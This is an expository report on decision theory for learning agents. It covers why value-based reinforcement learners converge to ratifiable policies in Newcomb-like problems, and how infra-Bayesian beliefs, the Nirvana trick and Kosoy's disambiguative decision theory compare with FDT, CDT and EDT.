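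Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows action a in state s. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the learner receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and revises the entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

Here α sets the speed of learning and γ is the discount factor. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where a higher temperature β makes it more random. Both usually become less random over time. The table has no entries for policies, so the learner cannot record that a policy of one-boxing leads to fuller boxes.

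### Newcomb's problem when the predictor reads probabilities

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The predictor knows p but can't foresee the random draw that settles the action, and it fills the opaque box with probability p. On average:

one-boxing pays 10p

two-boxing pays 10p + 5

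the policy earns p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing whatever the policy's probability p of one-boxing, but the policy earns more on average as p rises. The best policy therefore always one-boxes and earns 10 a round.

Suppose a softmax learner starts at p = 0.5 and earns 7.5 a round. Its estimates approach 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. Once its estimates are accurate, at a temperature of 5 it one-boxes 27% of the time and earns about 6.3 a round. At a temperature of 1 it one-boxes 0.7% of the time and earns about 5.03, roughly half of what it could have earned.

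The learner correctly estimates the reward of each action given the box contents that its current policy produces. Its regret shrinks to zero when regret is defined with the boxes held fixed as the predictor filled them.

### The ratifiability theorem

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward available to an agent that follows that policy. Their main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, at least in the states that the learner keeps visiting. The theorem has two conditions:

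1. The learner is greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of its taking an action with (almost) the highest estimate tends to 1.
2. Its estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges to π, its estimates converge to the true values of the actions under π.

To prove this, suppose the policy converges to π, and π sometimes takes action b although action a yields more reward under π. The second condition implies that the estimate for a ends up above the estimate for b by some fixed margin. The first condition then implies that the probability of taking b tends to zero, so π never takes b, which contradicts the assumption.

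The second condition holds for Q-learning and the related methods SARSA and Expected SARSA if T and R are continuous in the policy and the learner uses a table, tries every action infinitely often and has suitable learning rates. Continuity seems a mild requirement. For example, a predictor satisfies it if it runs the agent's program many times to estimate the agent's probabilities. Every environment that is continuous in this sense has at least one ratifiable policy.

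A learner that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies, since only the actions it still takes need to be equally good. It can one-box forever because it never finds out that two-boxing would yield 15. But this only happens if it had settled on one-boxing before it stopped exploring, and it could just as well have settled on something bad.

A few more problems show how far the best policy can be from the ratifiable ones. In Death in Damascus, Death knows the agent's probability of going to each city and picks his own city with the same probabilities. Survival is worth 10. In the coordination game, the agent plays an opponent that draws its move from the agent's own policy. They get 2 each if both say "a", 1 each if both say "b" and nothing otherwise. The opponent in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors also draws its move from the agent's policy, and the agent gets 1 for a win,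 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The last problem penalizes predictability. Action x pays 1 more than action y, but both payoffs fall by 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of x.

| Problem | Best policy and its average reward | Ratifiable policies and their average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always one-box: 10 | always two-box: 5 |
| Death in Damascus | each city half the time: 5 | the same policy: 5 |
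| Coordination game | always "a": 2 | always "a": 2; always "b": 1; "a" one time in three: 0.67 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | always the same move: 0 | each move a third of the time: −3 |
| Punished predictability | x with probability 0.505: 0.50 | always x: −24 |

The learner can converge to the best policy in Death in Damascus and the coordination game. In Death in Damascus, a softmax learner can do this by learning to use its own randomness, whereas the causal agent described earlier refused to pay $1 for a coin that Death couldn't predict.

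In the coordination game, the outcome depends on where the learner starts. Saying "a" gives an average reward of 2p and saying "b" gives 1 − p, where p is now the probability of saying "a", so a learner with p above 1/3 drifts to "a" and one below 1/3 drifts to "b". An FDT agent would choose "a". In a symmetric game of this kind, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves, meaning that neither player could gain by changing its move alone. In the prisoner's dilemma against such an opponent, the only ratifiable policy is to defect.

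In Newcomb's problem, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors and punished predictability, the theorem rules out every optimal policy. The loss can be arbitrarily large. For example, replacing the 100 in punished predictability with 1,000 lowers the ratifiable policy's reward to −249 but barely changes the best policy's reward.

Giving up exploration also doesn't help in that last problem. The best policy takes both actions, and x always gives a higher reward than y, so a learner that keeps taking both will learn this.

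### Learners that never settle

The theorem covers only learners whose policies converge, and some never do. An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't converge in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy chooses each city with equal probability, and an ε-greedy learner always gives one city a higher probability.

In simulations by Bell and colleagues, softmax learners converged reliably when they cooled slowly enough. The simulations used a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, goes to Aleppo two times in three and gets an average reward of 6.67. They set the temperature in round n to n raised to the power −α, where α is now the speed of cooling, and ran at least 20,000 learners for 5,000 rounds at each speed. They counted a run as converged if its final estimate for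 Aleppo was at least 5.5, since a learner stuck on Aleppo would end with an estimate near 5.

Cooling a softmax learner slowly doesn't always make it converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy takes each action equally often. A softmax learner close to that policy learns to move away from it, and they proved that such a learner almost surely never converges. They suspect, but did not prove, that softmax learners also never converge in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. A learner that mostly plays rock faces an opponent that mostly plays rock, so paper looks best. Once the learner has switched to paper, scissors looks best. In five simulated runs with ε = 0.01, ε-greedy learners kept cycling through the actions, and each cycle took longer than the one before.

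Failing to converge can even increase a learner's reward. Suppose an ε-greedy learner in Newcomb's problem has ε = 0.01, averages all its past rewards for each action, and starts out one-boxing. It earns about 9.9 a round. When it occasionally explores by two-boxing, it earns about 14.9 because the predictor still expects one-boxing. Its estimate for two-boxing climbs past 9.9, so it switches. The predictor then expects two-boxing, which now yields only 5.1, so the estimate falls back below 9.9 and the learner returns to one-boxing. In the long run it two-boxes on only about 2% of rounds. If ε shrinks slowly enough towards zero, the share of two-boxing shrinks too, though the learner never stops switching. This outcome satisfies the conditions that Bell and colleagues prove for long-run action frequencies, one of which is that all actions with a positive share must be equally good when the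 agent always plays them.

The same learner can also get stuck. If it starts out two-boxing, it earns 5.1 a round but only about 0.1 whenever it tries one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing. Even with this one predictor, whether a reinforcement learner two-boxes depends on how it explores, how it averages and where it begins.

### When the predictor foresees the action itself

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action with some fixed accuracy and the agent has no private source of randomness. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the distribution of rewards depends only on the action. With a 99% accurate predictor and the usual dollar payoffs, the learner's estimates approach the values an evidential agent calculates, so it one-boxes.

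Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, showed that this is an instance of a general rule. An agent that applies psychology's law of effect, repeating actions that were followed by high rewards in similar situations, ends up following EDT in a series of Newcomb-like problems. This is because the average reward that has followed an action is an estimate of the expected reward given that action, which is what an evidential agent maximises. In an earlier experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), unmodified learners faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and also learned the action with the highest expected utility.

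Suppose the predictor foresees the random draw with probability f and otherwise knows only p. With the dollar payoffs, one-boxing then pays $1,000,000 · f − $1,000 more than two-boxing, whatever p is, so the learner one-boxes once f exceeds 0.1%. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that can't foresee the draw is more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code can work out its probabilities. But a predictor that also had the seed of the program's random number generator could foresee every draw, so whether a learner one-boxes can depend on whether the predictor has the seed.

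XOR blackmail reverses the results. If the blackmailer foresees the draw, the learner finds termites only when it refuses, so it learns to pay, although a policy of refusing would cost less on average. If the blackmailer knows only the learner's probabilities, termites are equally common whether the learner pays or refuses, and it correctly learns to refuse. Across both problems, then, the learner acts like an evidential agent against predictors that foresee the draw, one-boxing and paying. A slowly cooling softmax learner two-boxes and refuses, like a causal agent, if the predictor knows only its probabilities. FDT recommends one-boxing and refusing against both kinds of predictor.

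Foreseeing the draw also doesn't help in problems where the agent has already seen how the coin landed or what the boxes contain. In counterfactual mugging, the learner's estimated value of paying after tails approaches −$100, and that of refusing approaches zero. The $10,000 arrives after heads, in a different state, so the learner never credits it to paying. In transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor, the learner learns to take both boxes when it sees that they are full, and never credits the full box to a habit of leaving the $1,000.

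A learner's behaviour also depends on where its reward comes from. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of each chosen action. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. For example, an overseer who calculates expected utility causally, without looking inside box B, will always score two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. A learner trained on those scores will two-box even if the predictor is perfect.

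### Planning with a known model

A learner with a complete model of its situation could plan instead of relying on averages. Everitt and colleagues defined how causal and evidential agents would do this over many steps. In each version, the value of a policy is the expected utility of the next observation plus the value of what follows. The versions differ in the probability they give to the next observation e, after a history h and an action a:

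action-evidential: μ(e | h, a)

policy-evidential: μ(e | h, a, the agent follows π from then on)

causal: μ(e | h, do(a))

In a sequential version of the parasite problem, seeing the doctor lowers utility by 4 and removes any parasite, an untreated parasite lowers utility by 10, and stroking a kitten raises it by 1. The policy-evidential agent plans not to stroke any kitten it meets, treats this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, so it sees the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor and strokes the kitten.

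In these definitions, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already has an accurate μ, which covers the hidden state of the world and the probability of each of the agent's own actions. They also require every action to have a positive probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't condition on it. They conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer.

They observe that a modeler can often move uncertainty from the hidden state to the randomness of the environment without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and observations. Both evidential agents then choose as before, but the causal agent may choose differently. So a record of actions and observations may not determine what CDT recommends, which helps explain why learning from averages tends to produce EDT. The learner gets the causal answer when it acts at random and nothing in the world predicts its random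 choice. Its actions then carry no information about the hidden state, so conditioning on an action gives the same result as intervening on it.

### What an agent would need to find the best policy

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable. Those who think it does can regard two-boxing as the correct thing to learn when facing a predictor that reads probabilities. But the learner ends up with 5 a round when it could have had 10, so two-boxing is the wrong thing to learn for an engineer who wants as much reward as possible.

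Switching to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, may not help. Bell and colleagues leave open how their results extend to these methods. The usual update leaves out the policy's effect on the boxes. It makes an action more likely when that action earns more reward than the alternatives under the current policy, and in their version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always does.

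One proposal keeps the causal calculation but has the agent consider that, if a predictor simulates it, it might be the simulation. In that case, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines when this makes the best policy ratifiable. In one of its examples, an agent can't ratify the best policy if it feeds its simulated policy straight into the rule that determines the outcome, but it can if it first transforms that policy suitably. The agent therefore has to know quite a lot about how the predictor uses the simulation, and a learner doesn't start out with that knowledge.

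The more direct approach is to estimate what each policy earns, 5 + 5p in the example, instead of what each action earns under the current policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the ratifiability theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. To do this by trial, a learner would have to keep to each policy long enough to see what it earns, which the standard update rules don't require.

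## Infra-Bayesian beliefs: sets of distributions and worst-case choice

To estimate each policy's reward, an agent needs beliefs about a world that contains its predictors, but it can't describe such a world in full. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, lets it describe only part of the world. A hypothesis can cover whatever pattern the agent has found and assign no probabilities to the rest. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest average reward that the hypothesis guarantees. These beliefs can also represent a predictor that the agent can't simulate.

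### Hypotheses that leave things out

Suppose the world produces an endless string of bits. The bits in even positions come from tosses of a fair coin. The agent has no idea where the bits in odd positions come from. A program that needs more computing power than the agent has might produce them, or someone who is predicting the agent might choose them.

An ordinary Bayesian still has to give every odd-numbered bit a probability. If it settles on 50%, it will accept a bet on any odd bit at slightly better than even odds. Whoever sets the odd bits could then predict its bets and make it lose them all. Spreading probability over many theories of the odd bits doesn't help, because their weighted average is another distribution with a definite probability for each bit. Kosoy told AXRP that a Bayesian agent has a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because it can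 only work with hypotheses it can compute.

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means it contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means it contains their limits. If there are only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The idea comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which has a long history (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*). Kosoy considers the connection with reinforcement learning the main novelty of her work with Appel.

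For the string of bits, let C be the set of all distributions in which each even bit has a 50% chance of being 1, whatever came before it. The odd bits can follow any pattern, and they can depend on earlier bits. The worst-case expectation of a reward f is the lowest expected value that any member of C gives it:

E_C[f] = min over μ in C of E_μ[f]

Here are some bets that each pay 1 if they win.

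| The bet wins if | Lowest expected reward | Highest expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| bit 2 is 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bit 1 is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bits 1 and 2 match | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bits 2 and 3 match | 0 | 1 |

Bits 1 and 2 match half the time because the coin for bit 2 lands after bit 1 is fixed. Bit 3 could be the opposite of bit 2 every time, so the last bet has no guaranteed payoff.

Suppose the agent holds two bets, one that bit 1 is 1 and another that it is 0. Each has a worst-case expectation of 0, but together they pay exactly 1 whatever the bit is. An agent with a credal set therefore has a reason to hedge, because a pair of bets can have a higher worst-case expectation than the sum of the two bets' separate worst-case expectations. This cannot happen with a single probability distribution, because the expected values of two bets always add up to the expected value of the pair.

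An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. It takes the worst case over the distributions in its set, not over outcomes, so it values a bet on the fair coin at 0.5 even though it might lose. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward will be at least the worst-case value. Requiring the set to contain the true distribution is weaker than requiring realizability, because the agent doesn't have to be able to compute that distribution or pick it out from the other members.

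A set that contained every possible distribution would be useless, since every policy would look equally terrible. So the agent has many hypotheses, each with a prior weight, and scores a policy by the weighted average of its worst cases. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does lowers every policy's score by the same amount, and therefore has no effect on the choice. (Critics still find the rule too pessimistic.)

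### Updating without changing one's mind

The obvious way to update a credal set is to condition each of its members on the observation. But this can make an agent abandon the policy it judged best. Kosoy and Appel illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and then has to say "heads" or "tails", without randomising. It is in one of two environments, and it has no probabilities for which:

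- In Copy, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse, it gets 0.5 after tails, whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

A policy of always saying "tails" earns 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse. A policy of naming the side that came up earns 1 in Copy but 0.25 in Reverse. The agent therefore prefers always saying "tails", because its worst-case average of 0.5 is higher than that of any other fixed policy.

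Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent conditions each environment on this, "heads" will earn 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse, and "tails" will earn 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent, although it had a clear preference before conditioning. Conditioning discards the fact that the agent would have earned more in Copy than in Reverse if the coin had landed tails, which made Reverse the environment to guard against.

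Conditioning each member separately also loses information about which member predicted the observation better. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, the new set contains the updated versions of both, with no record of that difference.

Kosoy and Appel attach two numbers to each distribution to keep this information. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scaling factor and b is a constant, and neither λ nor b is negative. It scores a reward f as

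λ · E_μ[f] + b

An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. As observations come in, λ keeps track of how probable μ made them, and b keeps track of the expected reward from branches that they have ruled out. Suppose the agent observes an event L, and let g be the reward it would have received in the outcomes outside L. Each affine measure then changes as follows:

new μ = μ conditioned on L

new λ = λ · μ(L)

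new b = b + λ · (1 − μ(L)) · E_μ[g | not L]

In the coin example, an agent that would have said "tails" after tails has these scores once it sees heads:

| Environment | λ | b | Score for "heads" | Score for "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Reverse | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

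These numbers match the ones the agent calculated before the toss, and it still says "tails". The update moves part of the expected reward into b but leaves the total unchanged. So any policy that matches what the agent would have done in the ruled-out branches keeps its score under every affine measure, and therefore keeps its worst-case score. This property, dynamic consistency, means the agent never has a reason to depart from the policy it chose at the start.

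An infradistribution is a closed convex set of affine measures that meets some further conditions. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a constant reward of 0 must have a worst-case score of 0, and a constant reward of 1 must have a worst-case score of 1. The set also includes everything that could be added without ever lowering a worst case, so that two beliefs that always give the same scores count as the same belief. (For this purpose the full definition allows some negative measure, provided that b is large enough to offset it.)

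An update usually changes the scaling, and the agent restores it by subtracting a constant from every score and dividing by a positive number. These operations don't change the ranking of policies. In the example, subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 gives both environments a λ of 1, with b = 0.5 for Copy and b = 0 for Reverse. When a belief is a single distribution, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

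Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition without sets. Any probability distribution can be treated as a linear rule that assigns an expected value to each reward function. An infradistribution assigns values by a monotone and concave rule. "Monotone" means that a higher reward never has a lower value, and "concave" means that a mixture of two reward functions is worth at least the average of their separate values, as in the pair of bets on bit 1.

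Dynamic consistency requires the agent to use more information when it updates. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the infra-Bayesian update depends on the agent's utility function and on its policy in the branches that did not happen, neither of which a Bayesian needs in order to update. In the coin example, if the agent would have said "heads" after tails, its b for Copy would have been 0, not 0.5.

### Encoding a predictor

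An ordinary environment responds to the agent's actions but not to its policy. Kosoy and Appel represent a predictor by a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy the agent might have. In each environment, the predictor acts on a fixed prediction, whether or not it is correct. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of these environments it is in.

False predictions must then be ruled out, so Kosoy and Appel give the agent an infinite reward if it ever does something that contradicts the fixed prediction. *Belief functions and decision theory*, one of the original posts on the theory, calls this reward Nirvana and defines it as a special observation that can occur at any time and ends the history. An environment that leads to Nirvana can't be the worst case, so the worst case always has a correct prediction.

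With the usual payoffs, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

| Policy | Prediction: one-box (box B full) | Prediction: two-box (box B empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent one-boxes, but without Nirvana, worst-case choice would make it two-box. One-boxing against a false prediction would then pay nothing, and two-boxing against one would pay $1,001,000, so the worst cases would be $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

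If the predictor is reliable, the agent never sees a false prediction, so none of its observations count against the hypothesis that a false prediction brings infinite reward, strange as that hypothesis may seem. By her own account, Kosoy first introduced the infinite reward ad hoc. She and Appel later noticed that they could get the same effect by letting the set of distributions be empty after a false prediction, because the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. An empty set represents a contradiction, so the hypothesis can be read as meaning that a false prediction is impossible, rather than that the agent would be rewarded for proving a predictor wrong.

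The trick also works without pessimism. An agent that judged policies by their best case would one-box if false predictions brought an infinite loss. But the worst-case rule guarantees a minimum payoff, whereas an agent that plans for the best case may do worse than it planned for.

Infinite rewards cause a problem when policies can randomise. A policy that chooses between one box and two by tossing a private coin contradicts either prediction half the time. Its expected reward is therefore infinite in both environments, and the agent would prefer it to anything else. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by allowing only deterministic policies. To randomise, an agent must use a device in the environment, and its hypotheses can then specify whether the device is fair and whether the predictor can read it. This is useful in Death in Damascus, where the agent's prospects depend on whether Death can foresee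 the result of its coin toss.

### Counterfactual mugging in full

Analyzing counterfactual mugging requires both the encoding of a predictor and the update rule. Adding $100 to every payoff ensures that none is negative. If the coin lands tails, the agent then gets $0 if it pays Omega and $100 if it refuses. On heads, it gets $10,100 if Omega predicted that it would pay on tails, and $100 otherwise.

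The hypothesis contains two environments. In one, Omega has predicted payment, so refusing on tails leads to Nirvana. In the other, Omega has predicted refusal, so paying on tails leads to Nirvana. Before the toss, the agent calculates:

1. If its policy is to pay, the worst case is that Omega predicted payment. This is worth 0.5 × $10,100 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,050.
2. If its policy is to refuse, the worst case is that Omega predicted refusal. This is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100.

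Then the coin lands tails. Both environments gave this a probability of 0.5, so λ is 0.5 for each. The value of the heads branch moves into b, which becomes 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 where Omega predicted payment and 0.5 × $100 = $50 where Omega predicted refusal. The agent now compares its actions:

| Action after tails | Omega predicted payment (b = $5,050) | Omega predicted refusal (b = $50) | Worst case |
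|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.5 × $0 + $5,050 = $5,050 | Nirvana | $5,050 |
| refuse | Nirvana | 0.5 × $100 + $50 = $100 | $100 |

The agent pays, and both options have the same values as before the toss. The agent will never receive the $5,050 from the heads branch, but that value still affects its choice because only paying is consistent with the environment that contains it. An agent that conditioned each environment on tails and dropped b would compare $0 for paying with $100 for refusing, and would refuse.

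Philosophers who think it is irrational to pay after tails have no reason here to change their minds, because Kosoy and Appel required dynamic consistency from the outset and looked for an update rule that would provide it. They showed that an agent can meet this requirement while updating step by step, instead of fixing a complete policy at the start and ignoring what it later learns.

For the version of the puzzle that replaces the coin with a digit of π, Kosoy proposes an extension in which the agent has access to a computer that can run any program, and treats this computer as part of its environment. The agent can then be uncertain about the result of a calculation in the same way as about a coin flip.

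### Belief functions

A set of environments can contain redundant members. Suppose an agent's action and the resulting outcome can each be 0 or 1. One environment always produces outcome 0, another always produces outcome 1, and a third produces the outcome that matches the action. An agent that takes action 0 can't tell the third environment from the first, and an agent that takes action 1 can't tell it from the second. Adding the third environment to the other two therefore never changes the worst case for any policy.

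For this reason, Kosoy and Appel work with belief functions. A belief function Θ assigns to each policy π a set Θ(π) of affine measures over the histories that π could produce. An FDT agent's kernel K gives one distribution for each policy, so it corresponds to the belief function in which Θ(π) contains only K(π) and measures that can never be the worst case.

Belief functions differ in how the world may depend on the policy:

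- A belief function is causal if ordinary environments can account for it. For every member of Θ(π), there must be an environment that produces this member when the agent follows π, and that produces some member of Θ(π′) when the agent follows any other policy π′.
- It is pseudocausal if policies that behave identically in every outcome that actually has a chance of occurring get the same treatment. If a member of Θ(π) gives positive probability only to outcomes that π′ could also have produced, it must belong to Θ(π′) as well.
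- An acausal belief function can depend on the policy in any way at all.

Counterfactual mugging is not causal, because the payment on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. But it is pseudocausal, because if the agent's policy is to pay, then with probability one half the coin lands tails and the agent pays. An agent whose policy is to refuse could never produce that outcome, so the definition of pseudocausality does not require the two policies to be treated the same.

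Kosoy and Appel proved that Nirvana converts any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one. A problem in which the world responds to the agent's policy thus becomes a problem about ordinary environments, the kind reinforcement learning already studies. The conversion can fail for acausal belief functions, as in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor.

### Transparent Newcomb and untested predictions

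In transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. If she wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes, she leaves B empty, so the agent never sees B full and nothing it does can prove her wrong.

*Infra Bayesianism Distillation Realizability and Decision*, an introductory LessWrong post, works through the four policies using smaller sums of money. With the usual payoffs, the calculation is as follows. Two of the four possible predictions share a column because both lead to a full box and have identical results.

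| Policy | Prediction: B only if full | Prediction: B only if empty, both if full | Prediction: always both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always B only | $1,000,000 | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| B only if empty, both if full | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| both if empty, B only if full | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| always both | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Two policies tie for the highest worst case, $1,000, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though a real perfect predictor would give the million to only one of them. The agent also ranks always taking B alone below always taking both, although taking B alone would have earned it the million.

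The problem violates pseudocausality. An agent that always takes both boxes will always find box B empty. An agent that takes both boxes only when B is empty could produce the same outcome, yet the predictor treats the two agents differently because of what they would do if B were full, a situation the first agent never sees. Parfit's hitchhiker also violates pseudocausality, since a driver who leaves the agent in the desert never finds out whether her prediction was right.

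On AXRP, Kosoy described a variant that does work, in which the predictor fills the box only if she predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it empty. For an agent with this policy, a false prediction can't lower the worst case. The predictor would leave the box empty, but the agent would then take it alone and prove the prediction wrong, so the worst case is still a full box. This variant isn't strictly pseudocausal either, but the outcomes that the definition would add are better for the agent than the ones it already expects, so they never affect its worst case.

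Kosoy suggested that one could accept pseudocausality as a condition of fairness. A fair environment could then respond to what the agent would do in other situations, as long as those situations have some probability of occurring. This is more precise than any definition of fairness Yudkowsky and Soares offer. It is also narrower, because they consider transparent Newcomb fair even when the predictor is perfect.

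Kosoy and Appel tried to extend the theory to cover such problems. A surmeasure is an affine measure that can give some Nirvana events an infinitesimal probability, written 0⁺, which is greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. In transparent Newcomb, an environment with a false prediction can then give the full box a probability of 0⁺. An agent that would take B alone has an infinitesimal chance of proving the prediction wrong. Since Nirvana is infinitely good, even that chance makes the environment's value infinite, so the worst case is once again a correct prediction. Infinitesimal probabilities extend the conversion into environments to acausal belief functions, but Kosoy said they complicate the mathematics a lot, and her later formalism does not use Nirvana.

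A simpler repair is to assume that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the time, she fills the box when she meant to leave it empty, or the reverse. Every situation then has a positive probability, so any policy that differs from the prediction has some chance of reaching Nirvana. The worst case for each policy is therefore that the predictor predicted it correctly. The agent then compares what each policy earns on average against a 99% accurate predictor and makes the same choice as an FDT agent.

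If the predictor makes no mistakes, the agent can supply the noise itself by occasionally doing something other than what it intended. In Kosoy's model, the predictor foresees the intended action, a biased coin sometimes reverses it, and the box is full or empty according to the result. Kosoy called this fix "a little hacky", though it is partly justified because learning algorithms need some random exploration anyway.

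Noise helps reliably only if Nirvana is infinite. Suppose Nirvana is worth $1,001,000, the largest prize in the problem, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. If the predictor falsely predicts that the agent will always take both boxes, an agent that would leave the $1,000 beside a full box gets 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 on average. Always taking both boxes yields the same average, so the two policies tie again. A finite Nirvana makes the mathematics neater and fits better with learning theory, as *Belief functions and decision theory* explains, but it works only if the agent has a reasonable chance of exposing a false prediction before too long.

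### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

One reader of *Infra Bayesianism Distillation Realizability and Decision* suspected that an agent using the Nirvana trick is just an evidential agent that gives no credence to worlds where the predictor is wrong. This is correct in Newcomb's problem, where such an evidential agent would also compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-box.

The two agents choose differently once they have observed something. After seeing tails in counterfactual mugging, the evidential agent refuses to pay even if it is certain that Omega predicts accurately, while the infra-Bayesian agent pays because of the difference in b.

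They also differ in XOR blackmail, where the evidential agent pays once the letter has arrived. For the infra-Bayesian agent, the worst case for either policy is again a correct prediction. If it pays, b still contains the cost of having termites without getting a letter. With a 1% chance of termites, it therefore goes on comparing the average losses from before the letter, $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, and it refuses. (Adding $1,000,000 to every payoff would make the scores positive without changing their order.)

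A closer comparison is with an evidential agent that never updates and treats its whole policy as evidence. If it gave no credence to false predictions, it would one-box, pay Omega and refuse the blackmailer. It would even get transparent Newcomb right against a perfect predictor, without surmeasures or noise. So the infra-Bayesian agent's choices in these problems are not new.

The agents differ in the knowledge they need. The evidential agent needs a probability distribution over everything that affects its reward, conditional on each policy it could follow. If someone also offers it a bet on the odd bits from the earlier example, it needs probabilities for those as well. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the fact that its predictor is reliable without assigning probabilities to the odd bits.

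## Disambiguative decision theory and when it agrees with functional decision theory

An infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, but not always in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Kosoy worked out what separates these cases and presented her results at the Agent Foundations 2025 conference. She calls the infra-Bayesian decision rule disambiguative decision theory (DDT) and compares it with FDT, CDT and EDT in a common notation. In her write-up, a forum post, she states most of the results without proof, though several follow from the definitions in a few lines. The numbers in the examples below are this report's own, calculated by applying her definitions to the payoffs used so far.

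### The decision rule

For each policy π, let the consistency event E_π be the set of outcomes in which nothing the agent is seen to do contradicts π. In Newcomb's problem, the consistency event for one-boxing contains every outcome in which the agent takes box B alone, whether the box is full or empty. Let L(o) be the loss in outcome o, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Then:

FDT: choose the policy π that minimises Σₒ K(π)(o) · L(o)

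This is the earlier rule with losses in place of utilities. K(π) assigns probability 1 to E_π because an agent whose policy is π never acts against π.

Instead of K, a DDT agent has a single belief Θ about everything that might happen, including its own actions. The belief is a supracontribution, which is a closed convex set of measures, each with total mass at most 1. A measure of mass 0.9 is like a probability distribution with a tenth of the probability missing, and the missing part can be read as the probability of a contradiction. A supracontribution also contains every measure smaller than one of its members. Including these smaller measures never affects the worst case, because a smaller measure can't have a higher expected loss.

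DDT: choose the policy π that minimises, over all π, the maximum over θ in Θ of Σₒ θ(o) · 1[o in E_π] · L(o)

The factor 1[o in E_π] is 1 if outcome o is consistent with π and 0 otherwise. To score a policy, the agent takes each measure in its belief, deletes the outcomes in which it acts against that policy, and adds up the remaining loss. The highest total is the policy's score. Kosoy chose the name because the deletion removes the belief's ambiguity about the agent's policy.

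A deleted outcome counts as a loss of 0, the best possible result. This serves the same purpose as the Nirvana reward, but with a finite value.

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes a problem in which an agent can bet that a statement is true, bet that it is false, or decline. A winning bet pays $2 and a losing bet costs $1. Omega predicts the agent's choices and offers only statements on which the agent would bet wrongly. A causal agent that gives a statement probability p values the two bets at 3p − 1 and 2 − 3p dollars. These values add up to $1, so the agent always values at least one bet at $0.50 or more. It therefore bets every time and always loses.

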